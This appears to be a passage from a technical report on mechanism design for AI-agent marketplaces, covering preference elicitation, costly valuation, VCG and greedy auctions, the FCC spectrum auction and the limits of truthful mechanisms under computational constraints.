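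Nisan and Segal's results imply that for submodular valuations, an ascending auction with one price per item cannot come arbitrarily close to the best welfare just by using smaller price steps. To do better, an operator has to quote prices for bundles, which again increases the number of prices.

### Shorter rankings for markets without money

Participants in matching procedures usually submit rankings instead of prices. Ranking 100 options by comparing two at a time takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

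One remedy is to ask for less detail. In *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026), each participant weights a few attributes, such as a school's test scores and distance, by how much it cares about them, and the operator rates every option on the same attributes. An option's value to a participant is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the participant's weight for that attribute. A shopping agent could set these weights after asking its user a few questions, and the user would disclose some general priorities instead of an opinion on every product. However, the weights cannot express that one attribute matters only when another is present. The mechanism is also not truthful, as Aldridge shows with an example of a participant who gains by misstating its weights.

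How much of its ranking an agent needs to report depends on the matching rule. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (Pápai, 2026) explains that under deferred acceptance, a participant that can obtain an option with some list can also obtain it by listing that option alone. An agent that knows which options it can obtain can therefore list only the one it wants, without revealing its other preferences, although it risks ending up with nothing if it is wrong. Pápai proves that this property fails under every rule that makes some participants better off than deferred acceptance and none worse off. Under one such rule, a student may have to list an extra school below the desired one, because a rejection at the extra school sets off a chain that frees the seat the student wants. For a large class of these rules, the number of options a participant may have to list grows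 without limit as the market grows.

Participants who examine too few options also hurt others, because two participants can't match if they never consider each other. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (Aguiar and Hong, 2026) studies a large random market in which each participant has d possible partners on average. In a stable outcome, where no two possible partners would both prefer each other to what they got, the share left unmatched is roughly e^(−√d). That is about 5% when d is 9 and about 0.25% when d is 36. Agents could reduce this share by examining more options than people do, though most models in Microsoft's simulated marketplace examined few.

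Operators can also keep earlier answers so they don't have to ask again. Aguiar and Hong document 9,502 applicants in Chilean school choice who moved to a better or new placement because the system had kept their earlier rankings.

### Elicitation guided by machine learning

Many questions in an iterative auction do not affect the outcome. In 2018, Gianluca Brero, Benjamin Lubin and Sven Seuken proposed a design in which the operator asks each bidder about a few bundles and trains a model to predict that bidder's values for the others. The operator then computes the allocation that would be best if the predictions were right, asks each bidder about the bundle it would receive, retrains the models and repeats. *Prices, Bids, Values* (2025), by Ermis Soumalias and colleagues, combines demand queries with value queries in such a design. In simulations, the combination cut welfare loss by up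 to a factor of ten compared with the best earlier method, while using up to 58% fewer queries.

These results are consistent with Nisan and Segal's theorem, which concerns the worst case. They depend on valuations having patterns a model can learn, so a bidder with unusual needs may fare badly. The user answers fewer questions but may give up more privacy, because the operator gains a model that predicts the user's value for bundles the user was never asked about.

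Language models can take over more of the conversation. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), David Huang and colleagues placed a language model between the bidder and the auction. The model questioned the bidder in ordinary language, inferred values for bundles and passed them on in a formal bidding language. In simulations, the best version came close to the efficient outcome with a fifth of the queries that a classical learning method needed. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias and colleagues used language models as proxies for students in course allocation and improved efficiency by up to 20%. If the proxy runs on the user's side, the conversation can stay private and only the inferred values reach the operator, but the operator then can't tell whether the user considered a value carefully or the model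 guessed it.

### When finding out the value is costly

An agent may have to read documents, run forecasts or search for a better plan before it knows what an item is worth. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm give the example of firms that bid to deliver a parcel. The lowest bid wins, and a firm that computes for longer finds a better route and can bid lower. In other cases, computing only reduces the agent's uncertainty about the value.

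In their model, an agent has algorithms that it can stop at any time and that give better answers the longer they run. It also has a statistical forecast of how much each further step would help, and it pays for each step. If it has spent an amount of computation t, its gain is

v(t) − p − cost(t),

where v(t) is the value it has found and p is its payment. Its strategy covers what to compute as well as what to bid, and it may spend computation on its rivals' valuation problems as well as its own. Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation.

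A simple case shows why an agent would want to. Suppose a data set is worth 100 to a user if it is usable and 0 if it isn't, with equal probability, and checking it costs 10. The seller holds a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the only rival bids either 10 or 50, with equal probability.

| What the agent does | Average gain if the rival bids 10 | Average gain if the rival bids 50 | Overall average |
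|---|---|---|---|
| Bids 50 without checking the data | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always checks the data first | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Pays 1 to learn the rival's bid, then checks only if it is 50 | 39 | 14 | 26.5 |

The agent does best by investigating its rival. It no longer has a strategy in the second-price auction that is best whatever others do, because whether it should check the data depends on the price it expects to pay.

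An ascending auction solves the problem in this example. The agent stays in until the price passes 10 and checks the data only if the rival is still bidding. It earns 27.5 on average without computing the rival's valuation. The auction must be slow enough for the agent to pause and compute. Ascending auctions don't solve the problem in general. Larson and Sandholm show that agents may still spend computation on rivals' valuations in these auctions, even though the bidding reveals some of that information.

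In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm examine whether any mechanism could remove agents' incentive to deliberate about rivals. They also require that the operator leave the work of forming preferences to the agents, and that no agent act in a way that leads others to rule out its true valuation. The outcome must also depend on what the agents do, which excludes trivial rules such as always giving the item to the same agent. They prove that no mechanism can meet all four requirements in dominant strategies across every setting of the kind they model, in which valuations are private and each agent's algorithms and costs are common knowledge.

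The theorem does not rule out a good solution for a particular market. When a seller offers an item to one agent after another at a fixed price, each agent knows the price and often needs to think only about its own value, though the seller has to guess a good price. An operator can also give up the first requirement and do some of the computing itself. If ten bidders would each pay 10 to run the same check on a data set, the operator could run it once and publish the result, saving 90. Larson and Sandholm's *Miscomputing Ratio* proposes a measure of how much can be lost when agents choose selfishly what to compute. The operator could go further and collect each agent's algorithms, costs and data, and do all the deliberating. The revelation principle holds in this form, but Larson and Sandholm consider it unrealistic because agents would have to send too much information and the operator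 would have to do too much computing. This arrangement would also leave users with almost no privacy.

### What the agent knows about its user

An agent that acts for a person is often limited mainly by how much attention the user can give it. The interviews in Anthropic's Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, and one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but a second snowboard was worth little to him. A list of likes and dislikes is not enough to determine a user's valuations, because the value of an item depends on what else the user has.

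Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured this gap. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents based on Claude then pitched, haggled over and swapped the books on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the one the participant's agent produced.

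The agent and its user agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But the agent would still pick the book its user liked less in about two of every five choices between two books. It is harder to judge how much these errors matter, because the measure gives a mix-up between two equally appealing books the same weight as one between the best and the worst.

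Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to such gaps in what the agents knew. When the researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. A user who wants better results should therefore describe their tastes and possessions to the agent before coaching it on tactics. This advice assumes the user tells the agent the truth.

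For a short list of known items, asking the user to compare them directly works better than an interview. A person can put ten books in order with at most 22 comparisons, and the agent then knows which book they prefer in each of the 45 pairs. An interview is more useful when the list is long or when nobody knows in advance what will be on offer. An agent could use both, starting with a general conversation and asking for two or three direct comparisons once trading has narrowed the options. This interrupts the user a second time, and the market must stay open long enough for them to answer.

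A chat about books also reveals little sensitive information. To negotiate a salary or an insurance policy well, an agent would need to know about its user's savings, health and other offers, and leaking any of these would weaken the user's position. If the agent sends only bids or answers to demand queries, the other participants have less opportunity to extract such facts than in free conversation.

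## Choosing winners and prices when the best allocation is hard to compute

Once the bids are in, the operator has to choose the winners and set their payments. Suppose three firms, P, A and B, bid for two blocks of time on a computer. P has a job that needs both blocks and is worth 10 to it. A wants only block 1, which is worth 7 to it, and B wants only block 2, which is worth 6 to it. The operator can serve P, for a welfare of 10, or A and B, for a welfare of 13.

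### The VCG rule

VCG accepts A and B and charges each the loss it causes the others. If A had not bid, the operator would have served P, and the other bidders would have received a value of 10. With A present, they receive only B's 6, so A pays 10 − 6 = 4. B likewise pays 10 − 7 = 3, and P pays nothing.

For any one bidder, let r(x) be the value it reports for an allocation x, R(x) the total that all the others report for x, and M the highest value that R(x) can reach. The operator picks the allocation x* that maximises r(x) + R(x), and the bidder pays

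p = M − R(x*).

The proof that honesty is best is short. If the bidder's true valuation is v, its gain is

v(x*) − p = v(x*) + R(x*) − M.

The bidder cannot affect M, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the operator to pick the allocation with the highest v(x) + R(x). The operator maximises r(x) + R(x), so reporting r = v makes it choose that allocation, whatever the others report. P, for example, could win only by bidding more than 13, and would then pay 13 for a job worth 10. An honest bidder also never loses money, because the highest v(x) + R(x) is at least M.

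Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) write in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that VCG is the only truthful sealed-bid auction that always finds the best allocation and involves no payments to or from losers. VCG has drawbacks even with unlimited computing power. Winners can pay less than a losing bidder offered, as when A and B together pay 7 for blocks that P offered to buy for 10. Groups of bidders, or bidders using false names, can also manipulate the rule.

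### Why finding the winners is hard

Choosing which bids to accept is called winner determination. A special case is set packing, the problem of choosing as many sets as possible from a list so that no two share a member. If each set is the bundle that a bidder wants and every bid is worth 1, the best allocation is the largest collection of non-overlapping sets. A fast method for winner determination would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem of set packing quickly.

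*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, shows directly why the best allocation is hard to compute. Suppose some pairs of people in a group refuse to work together, and the task is to find the largest team without such a pair. This can be turned into an auction with one item for each such pair, where each person bids 1 for the bundle of all items that involve them. Two bids overlap exactly when the two people refuse to work together, so the best allocation gives the largest team. Finding that team is NP-hard, so finding the best allocation is too. With k items, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an approximation ratio noticeably below √k (10 for 100 items), unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result holds even if every bidder is honest and wants only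 one bundle.

Some markets are small enough to avoid this difficulty. Ten blocks form only 1,024 sets, so an operator can work out the best use of each set from the best uses of smaller ones, however many bids arrive. Larger markets can avoid it if the goods are related in a simple way. In *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) study agents that buy computing services which depend on one another, as when image recognition needs both a camera feed and a hosted model. They prove that if the dependencies branch like a tree, the operator can find the best allocation in polynomial time and keep agents honest. Cross-links between branches can destroy both properties, so they propose that intermediaries package the interdependent services into standard units and sell those instead. In simulations, this reduced price swings by up to 70–75%.

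### What exact solvers manage

An exact solver typically splits the problem into cases, such as accepting or rejecting P's bid, and computes an upper bound on the welfare in each case, usually by allowing fractions of bids to be accepted. These bounds let it rule out cases without trying every combination of bids. Once it has found the allocation to A and B, worth 13, it can drop the case in which P wins, because welfare in that case cannot exceed 10. If the solver runs out of time, its best allocation falls short of the optimum by at most the gap between that allocation's welfare and the highest remaining bound.

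The US broadcast incentive auction used such methods on a large scale. Between March 2016 and April 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile companies. The sale raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017, *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*). The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with their neighbours. The best outcome would keep on air the most valuable set of stations that could fit and buy out the rest.

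The United States and Canada had 2,990 stations, with more than 2.5 million rules about which pairs of stations could not use which channels. Newman and colleagues computed exact VCG outcomes for 218 stations around New York. Twenty of these calculations together took most of five years of processor time, or about three months each. At national scale, the FCC's advisers could not find the exact optimum even with weeks on high-performance computers.

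### How approximation breaks VCG

An operator short of time could use a greedy rule, which ranks the bids by some score and goes down the list, accepting every bid that shares no items with one already accepted. One score that Lehmann and colleagues analyse is the bid amount divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle. P's score is 10/√2, or about 7.07, A's is 7 and B's is 6. The rule accepts P and must then reject A and B, so welfare is 10 instead of 13.

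Suppose the operator keeps the VCG payment formula but uses the greedy rule for all its calculations. If P had not bid, the rule would have accepted A and B, who report a total of 13. P's bid leaves them with nothing, so P pays 13 for a bundle worth 10 and loses 3. P does better by bidding 9. Its score then falls to 6.36, the rule accepts A and B, and P pays nothing.

The VCG proof fails here because the operator no longer picks the allocation with the highest v(x) + R(x). If its allocation is always within d of the best, an honest bidder gets within d of the highest possible total, so it can gain at most d by lying. In the example, d is 3, and P gains exactly 3.

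A solver that stops with a possible error of a few cents therefore gives bidders little reason to lie. But d depends on the welfare of the whole market, so it can be large compared with a single bidder's payment. Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals in the VCG formula would distort a station's price by 20 times the average station's value.

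### Critical prices

Lehmann and colleagues repair the greedy rule by changing the payments so that each winner pays its critical price, the lowest bid that would still have won. P wins as long as its score is above A's 7, so its critical price is 7√2, or about 9.90, and it gains about 0.10. As in a second-price auction, P's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

To find a winner's price, the operator looks further down the list for the first bid that it rejected only because of that winner. The winner pays that bid's score multiplied by the square root of the number of items the winner receives. If there is no such bid, the winner pays nothing.

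Critical prices work only if the rule is monotone, meaning that a winning bid still wins when the bidder offers more money or drops items from the bundle. Suppose a rule accepted P's bid at 8 but rejected it at 10. If P's job were worth 8, P would have to pay at most 8 or it would stay away. If P's job were worth 10, P could then bid 8 and gain at least 2, so no payments could make it bid truthfully. The greedy rule is monotone because either change moves a bid up the list and creates no new overlaps. Bidders also cannot gain by lying about their bundles, because asking for extra items can only raise the price and leaving out a necessary item makes the rest worthless.

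The square root prevents two opposite errors. If the operator ranked bids by amount alone, one bid of 1.01 for all k items could displace k single-item bids of 1 each. If it ranked them by amount per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item could displace a bid of k for all k items. In either case, welfare could be little more than 1/k of the optimum. With the square root, welfare is always at least 1/√k of the optimum, which is essentially the best that any polynomial-time method can guarantee.

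The proof compares the bids in the best allocation with those the greedy rule accepts. For each bid, let a be the amount, w the number of items and s = a/√w the score.

1. Each bid in the best allocation is either accepted by the greedy rule or blocked by an accepted bid with at least as high a score.
2. An accepted bid with w items can block at most w bids from the best allocation, because those bids do not overlap.
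3. The sum of s² over the best allocation is therefore at most the sum of ws² over the accepted bids. Since ws² = a², this is at most G², where G is the greedy rule's welfare.
4. The best welfare is the sum of s√w over the best allocation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most the square root of the sum of s² times the square root of the sum of w, and so at most G√k.

The repair covers only bidders who each want one bundle. Suppose A still bids 7 for block 1, and a new firm, C, values block 2 alone at some amount x below 7 and both blocks together at y. The greedy rule gives C both blocks if y is above 9.90, and only block 2 otherwise. C's price for each outcome can't depend on its own bids, or it would choose the bids that gave it the lowest price. C will bid honestly on both sides of the threshold only if it is indifferent between the outcomes when y is 9.90, so both blocks must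 cost 9.90 − x more than block 2 alone. That difference is 8.90 when x is 1 and 3.90 when x is 6, but the prices can't depend on x. Lehmann and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no payments make the greedy rule truthful for bidders who want more than one bundle. A company that runs several agents in one auction, each bidding for a different bundle, is one of these bidders.

### Clock auctions and the FCC's solution

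A clock auction reaches a greedy outcome through changing prices instead of sealed bids. In an ascending version for the two blocks, the operator raises a base price and quotes each bidder that price times a fixed weight. A bidder may leave for good at any time, and its price stops rising once it no longer conflicts with anyone still in the auction. If A and B have weight 1 and P has weight 2, P leaves when the base price reaches 5, and A and B win at 5 each. If P's weight is √2 instead, B leaves at 6, A leaves at 7, and P wins at about 9.90, the same result as under the greedy rule with critical prices. Honest play is best in both cases, but only the weight of 2 maximizes welfare.

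The FCC ran the process downwards because it was buying. It quoted each station a high price for going off the air, then lowered the quotes round by round. A station that refused a lower price left the auction and kept broadcasting, possibly on a different channel. Before lowering a station's price, software checked whether the station would still fit alongside those that had already left the auction. If it would not, its price froze and the FCC bought it at that price. The weights used to set the quotes grew with the square root of the product of a station's audience and the number of stations it might interfere with, so stations that were easy to fit in got lower quotes and tended to leave early.

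A station with one licence only had to stay in the auction while the price exceeded the value it placed on the licence. It had to trust that prices could never rise and that it could leave whenever its price fell, but it did not need to understand the software or trust that the FCC was computing the right optimum. As in an ascending auction, the winners never revealed their exact values.

Checking whether a set of stations fits is NP-hard too, and Milgrom and Segal put the number of checks at about 75,000. But in practice the checks were much easier than finding the best set. In simulated auctions by Newman and colleagues, more than 97% of the checks in the main band needed only to add the new station to the previous channel plan. For the harder ones, the team built a portfolio of eight search programs that ran in parallel, and used software to tune them on problems from earlier simulations.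 On 10,000 hard test cases, the portfolio solved 96% within a minute. The best of 20 existing logic solvers solved 80%, and two leading commercial optimisation packages each solved fewer than half. When a check ran out of time, the FCC assumed the station did not fit and froze its price. This could make the auction more expensive, but it gave no single-licence station a reason to lie.

The designers also changed the problem to make it easier to compute. Measuring the combined interference of a complete channel plan took days, so the FCC considered only pairs of stations and ruled out any pairing in which a station would lose more than 0.5% of its audience. Congress had already changed stations' rights with a 2012 law that guaranteed each one a channel, but not its current one. The FCC could therefore move a station that asked too high a price to another channel, so the station could no longer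 hold up the clearing of its old one.

In 20 simulations of the New York region by Newman and colleagues, the clock auction removed stations worth 4.8% more, on average, than the least valuable set that could have made room. It paid them 24% less than VCG would have. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, a later study by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, estimates that if the auction had used the best existing solver instead of the custom one, payments and lost value could both have been over 20% higher.

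The same study criticises the FCC's method of deciding how many channels to clear. The FCC began with a target of 21, for which stations wanted $86.4 billion and mobile companies offered $23.5 billion. It then reduced the target in stages to 14. In the simulations, this cost 4–50% more than aiming for the final target from the start. All these simulations rely on estimates of what stations were worth. They also assume honest bidding, but owners of several stations could sometimes gain by withholding one to raise the price of the others.

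### Searching a smaller set of allocations exactly

The VCG proof still holds if the operator considers only some of the possible allocations, as long as that set is fixed and the operator finds the best allocation in it. Under a maximal-in-range rule, the operator fixes such a set before seeing any bids, finds the exact best allocation in it, and applies the VCG formula to the same set. The greedy rule is not maximal-in-range. It serves A and B when P bids 9, so that allocation is in its range, but it does not choose that allocation when P bids 10, even though serving A and B is still worth more, at 13.

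The simplest such rule sells everything as one lot. P wins with 10 and pays 7, A's value for the pair. With n bidders, the approximation ratio is n. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg, 2018) describes much better ranges for identical items, including one by Shahar Dobzinski and Noam Nisan that achieves a ratio of 2.

Suppose ten agents bid for a million identical units of computing time. The operator divides the units into 100 lots of 10,000 and considers only allocations of whole lots. Each agent reports its value for every number of lots from 1 to 100. The operator then goes through the agents one at a time and records the highest welfare that the agents so far can get from each number of lots, which takes a few tens of thousands of steps.

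This achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. In the best allocation of single units, the agent that receives the most gets at least 100,000 units. If that agent accounts for at least half of the welfare, the operator can give it all the lots. If not, the operator can take away its units and use them to round the other nine agents up to whole lots, which takes fewer than 90,000 units and keeps more than half of the welfare. Both allocations are in the range, so the best one in the range is at least as good.

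The operator can do better by fixing a set of lotteries over allocations and picking the one with the highest average welfare. Dughmi and colleagues report that, for identical items, Dobzinski and Dughmi found a polynomial-time rule of this type that comes as close to the best welfare as the operator wants. Without lotteries, no polynomial-time rule that picks from a fixed range can guarantee more than half of the best welfare. The limits on such rules are much stricter for many other valuations.

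### Randomised rounding

In 2005 Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy published a general way to build truthful lotteries. It starts from the fact that winner determination often becomes easy if the operator can accept fractions of bids. The two-block example has no use for fractions, since serving A and B in full is already the best fractional solution. With three blocks they can matter. Suppose P wants blocks 1 and 2 for 10, Q wants blocks 2 and 3 for 9, and R wants blocks 1 and 3 for 8. Any two of them overlap, so the best real allocation serves P alone, for a welfare of 10. The method works as follows:

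1. The operator finds the best fractional allocation. It gives each bidder half of its bundle, for a welfare of 13.5.
2. It computes VCG payments for this allocation. Without P, the others could reach 9, and with P they get 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, so P's payment is 0.5. The payments of Q and R are 1 and 0.5.
3. It divides all the fractions and payments by a fixed factor, the largest possible ratio between fractional and real welfare. For three blocks and bidders who each want one bundle, this is 1.5. Each fraction falls from 1/2 to 1/3.
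4. It finds a lottery over real allocations that gives each bidder its bundle with exactly that probability. Here, it serves one of the three at random. P, Q and R pay 1, 2 and 1 if they win, which matches their reduced payments on average.

Bidding honestly was each bidder's best strategy in the fractional auction, and dividing every value and payment by the same number does not change that. The average welfare is 9, and the best possible is 10.

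The factor must be the same whatever the bids are, or bidders would try to influence it. This makes the rule wasteful in easy cases. If only P, A and B bid for the three blocks, the operator would serve A and B with probability 2/3 and otherwise sell nothing. For general valuations over k items, the factor is on the order of √k, so with many items the rule loses most of the possible welfare on average, even when the bids hardly conflict. The greedy rule has a similar guarantee but usually does much better than its worst case. Honesty also maximises only the average gain, so a user who dislikes risk might prefer to lie. Bidders must also trust the operator to draw the lottery fairly.

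### Sequential posted prices

An operator can also avoid winner determination by setting a price for each item in advance and approaching the agents one at a time. Each agent buys the bundle it likes best from what is left. It cannot influence the prices it faces and has only one chance to buy, so it gains nothing by misrepresenting its preferences. It still has to search for its best bundle, as it would to answer a demand query.

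The outcome depends on the prices and sometimes on the order in which the buyers arrive. At 5.50 per block, P declines because both blocks would cost 11, and A and B buy, which gives the highest possible welfare of 13. At 4 per block, P buys both blocks if it comes first, which gives a welfare of 10, but A and B buy if they come before P. At 6.50, only A buys.

An operator selling a single item can guarantee half of the best welfare on average if it knows the distribution of each bidder's value and the values are independent. It sets the price T at half the average of the highest value. Let q be the probability that nobody buys. The revenue is then (1 − q)T on average. Each bidder finds the item still available with probability at least q, regardless of that bidder's value. If everyone found it available, the bidders' gains would add up to at least the highest value minus T, which averages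 T. Their actual gains therefore average at least qT, so welfare, which is revenue plus gains, averages at least T.

In 2015, Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier extended this guarantee to many items. Their extension holds for any order of arrival and for a class of valuations that includes submodular ones. It does not cover P's valuation, because P values its second block more than its first.

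### Choosing among the rules

| Rule | Outcome with P, A and B | Guaranteed approximation ratio | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG with an exact solver | A and B win and pay 4 and 3 | 1 | Few items, or bids that the solver can handle in time |
| Greedy rule with critical prices | P wins and pays 9.90 | √k for k items | Fast markets where each user wants one bundle |
| Clock auction with weight 2 for P | A and B win and pay 5 each | None in general | High stakes, time for many rounds, bidders who distrust complex calculations |
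| Maximal-in-range rule (one lot) | P wins and pays 7 | n for n bidders; 2 for identical items sold in suitable lots | Large quantities of identical units |
| Randomised rounding | A and B win and pay 4 and 3 | Of the order of √k, on average | Complicated valuations, users who accept lotteries |
| Posted price of 5.50 per block | A and B win and pay 5.50 each | 2 on average, for submodular valuations from known distributions | Agents that arrive one at a time, predictable demand |

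The outcomes in the table depend on well-chosen weights and prices that an operator would have to set before seeing the bids. The guarantees describe worst cases, so an operator should also compare the rules on bids like those it expects. If an exact solver reliably finishes on such bids, VCG is hard to beat on welfare. For an exchange that must allocate computing time every second, the greedy rule is more realistic, as long as most users need one bundle at a time.

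A mechanism that uses VCG when the solver finishes and the greedy rule when it does not is not truthful. P gains nothing under VCG and 0.10 under the greedy rule, so it would profit from submitting extra bids that slow the solver down. The operator should choose one rule in advance and keep to it, or use one that tolerates time-outs, as the FCC did.

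## How much welfare truthful rules lose under limited computing time

A fast rule for choosing winners may lose welfare even if every bidder is honest, because the best allocation often takes too long to compute. Requiring the rule to be truthful can add to this loss. The requirement adds almost nothing when each bidder wants one particular bundle, because the greedy rule with critical prices guarantees about as much welfare as any polynomial-time method can. The extra loss can be much larger when bidders have different values for many bundles.

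### Diminishing returns

Researchers have mostly studied this question for submodular valuations, which have diminishing returns. Suppose either of two machines is worth 6 to a user and both together are worth 9. The second machine then adds only 3, so the valuation is submodular. If both were worth 14, the second machine would add 8 and the valuation would not be. In general, for every bundle S contained in a bundle T, and every item j outside T,

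v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T).

A value query asks what a given bundle is worth. With polynomially many value queries, an operator that ignores incentives can use an algorithm by Jan Vondrák to guarantee 1 − 1/e of the best welfare, or about 63%, and no method can guarantee more with that many. Truthful mechanisms do far worse. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski, 2010) proves that, for any constant ε above 0, a truthful mechanism needs exponentially many value queries to achieve an approximation ratio of m^(1/2 − ε) for m items. With polynomially many, it can guarantee only about 1/√m of the best welfare. For 100 items, that is on the order of 10%, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

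A simple truthful rule from 2005 comes close to this limit. The operator considers only allocations in which one bidder gets everything or each bidder gets at most one item, picks the best of these and charges VCG payments. This guarantees at least 1/(2√m) of the best welfare, or 5% for 100 items. In the best allocation, either the bidders who get at least √m items or those who get fewer account for at least half of the welfare. If the bidders with more items do, there are at most √m of them, so giving everything to the one with the highest value preserves at least 1/√m of the group's welfare. If the bidders with fewer items do, each has some item worth at least 1/√m of its bundle, and the operator can give each bidder that item.

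### The menu each bidder faces

Dobzinski's proof starts from the taxation principle. Once the other bidders' reports are fixed, a truthful mechanism in effect offers each bidder a menu of bundles at prices that its own report cannot affect, and gives it the bundle with the highest value minus price. In the earlier auction of two blocks of computer time, P bid 10 for both blocks and B bid 6 for block 2. VCG therefore offers A block 1 for 4, block 2 for 10, or both blocks for 10.

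A mechanism with a good welfare guarantee must offer some bidder a long menu. Suppose each of n bidders cares about a random selection of the items, on average a 1/n fraction of them, and hardly values the rest. High welfare requires giving bidders many of the items they care about. Since a bidder might care about any of enormously many selections, some bidder's menu must contain exponentially many bundles. Dobzinski shows that many of these bundles have the same size and nearly the same price, while larger bundles cost noticeably more.

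A bidder's best choice among these bundles can then be hard to find. Suppose a menu offers any group of up to 15 of 30 machines for 10, and any larger group for 11. A bidder has a submodular valuation that values groups of up to 14 machines at 1 per machine, one special group of 15 at 14.9, all other groups of 15 at 14.5, and anything larger at 15. The bidder gains 4.9 from the special group, 4.5 from any other group of 15, and at most 4 from anything else. A truthful mechanism must therefore assign the special group, and with value queries it may have to check every group of 15 to find it.

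An ordinary algorithm can skip this search, since any other group of 15 gives the user 97% of the value, but a truthful mechanism cannot, because a user who received another group would gain by misreporting. The mechanism must either keep the menu short, which lowers welfare, or search a long menu exactly, which takes too much time.

The theorem has force only in large markets. For a guarantee of 10/n of the best welfare with n bidders, Dobzinski's formula requires at least

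e^(m/n²) / (10n²m⁶)

value queries from a deterministic mechanism. With 50 bidders and a million items, guaranteeing a fifth of the best welfare takes more than 10^133 queries. With 100 items the formula never requires even one query, so the 10% figure illustrates the trend and is not a proven limit for a market of that size.

### Valuations written as formulas or programs

Replacing value queries with a short formula or program for the user's valuation, which the operator could analyse directly, does not solve the problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012) proved that, for a class of submodular valuations with short descriptions, no deterministic truthful mechanism that runs in polynomial time can achieve a ratio of m^(1/2 − ε), unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised methods exist for every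 problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Dobzinski and Vondrák construct a valuation in which a bundle earns a small bonus if it corresponds to a solution of a satisfiability problem, which asks for values of true and false that make a logical formula true. The operator can quickly compute the value of any given bundle, but finding the best one requires solving the formula, which is NP-hard. The valuation also has to fit the mechanism's menu, which is too long to write out, so they include a description of the mechanism in the valuation, which makes it possible to check whether a given bundle is on the menu. The bonus is only 1/m⁴, so the theorem does not rule out mechanisms under which a bidder can gain a trivial amount by lying.

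They also proved that no polynomial-time randomised rule can guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare for all such valuations, even if honest bidding only has to maximise a bidder's expected gain. The proof relies on the related assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

Both assumptions remain unproven. Both would be false if P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had assigned their strongest internal models to determine whether P = NP, so far without success. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October, announced that the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but this does not settle whether NP = RP.

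Users are unlikely to have valuations that contain a copy of the mechanism, but truthful rules of one kind also lose welfare when bidders simply have a cap on their total value. For example, an advertiser might value slots at 30 each up to a total of 100, so that four slots are worth 100 instead of 120. For a fixed number of such bidders, polynomial-time algorithms that don't have to be truthful can come as close to the best welfare as the operator wants. Dughmi and colleagues proved that maximal-in-range rules, which apply VCG to a fixed set of allocations, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare for k bidders in polynomial time, again assuming that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits. Selling everything as one lot already guarantees 1/k. Other kinds of truthful rules might do better.

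### Demand queries and lotteries

A single demand query, which asks what a bidder would buy at given prices, can find the special group of 15 machines. Dobzinski's lower bound therefore does not apply to agents that can answer such queries, though answering them is NP-hard for Dobzinski and Vondrák's valuations.

With demand queries, the operator can use sequential posted prices, but good prices are hard to find without knowing the distribution of valuations. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, achieve a ratio of order log log m by approaching the bidders in random order and mixing two kinds of offer, prices for single items and one price for everything. Their mechanism is universally truthful, meaning that honesty is a bidder's best choice even if it knows the outcome of the mechanism's random choices. It works for all submodular valuations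 and for the wider XOS class, in which a bidder has several lists of item values and values a bundle by the list that gives it the highest total.

Reaching this ratio took two decades. The first such lottery, in 2006, had a ratio of order log² m, and the best one before October 2026 had a ratio of order (log log m)². log log m grows much more slowly than √m. As the number of items m rises from 100 to a million, √m rises from 10 to 1,000, while log log m (base 2) rises only from 2.7 to 4.3. These figures omit constant factors. Nobody has proved that a constant ratio is impossible.

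*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) and *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) compare how much welfare is lost by requiring truthfulness for other kinds of valuation. The table shows the best known ratios for mechanisms that use polynomial communication, again omitting constant factors.

| Valuations | Ignoring incentives | Truthful, with lotteries | Truthful, without lotteries |
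|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | Just under 1.58 | log log m | √(m/log m) |
| Any | √m | √m | m/log m |

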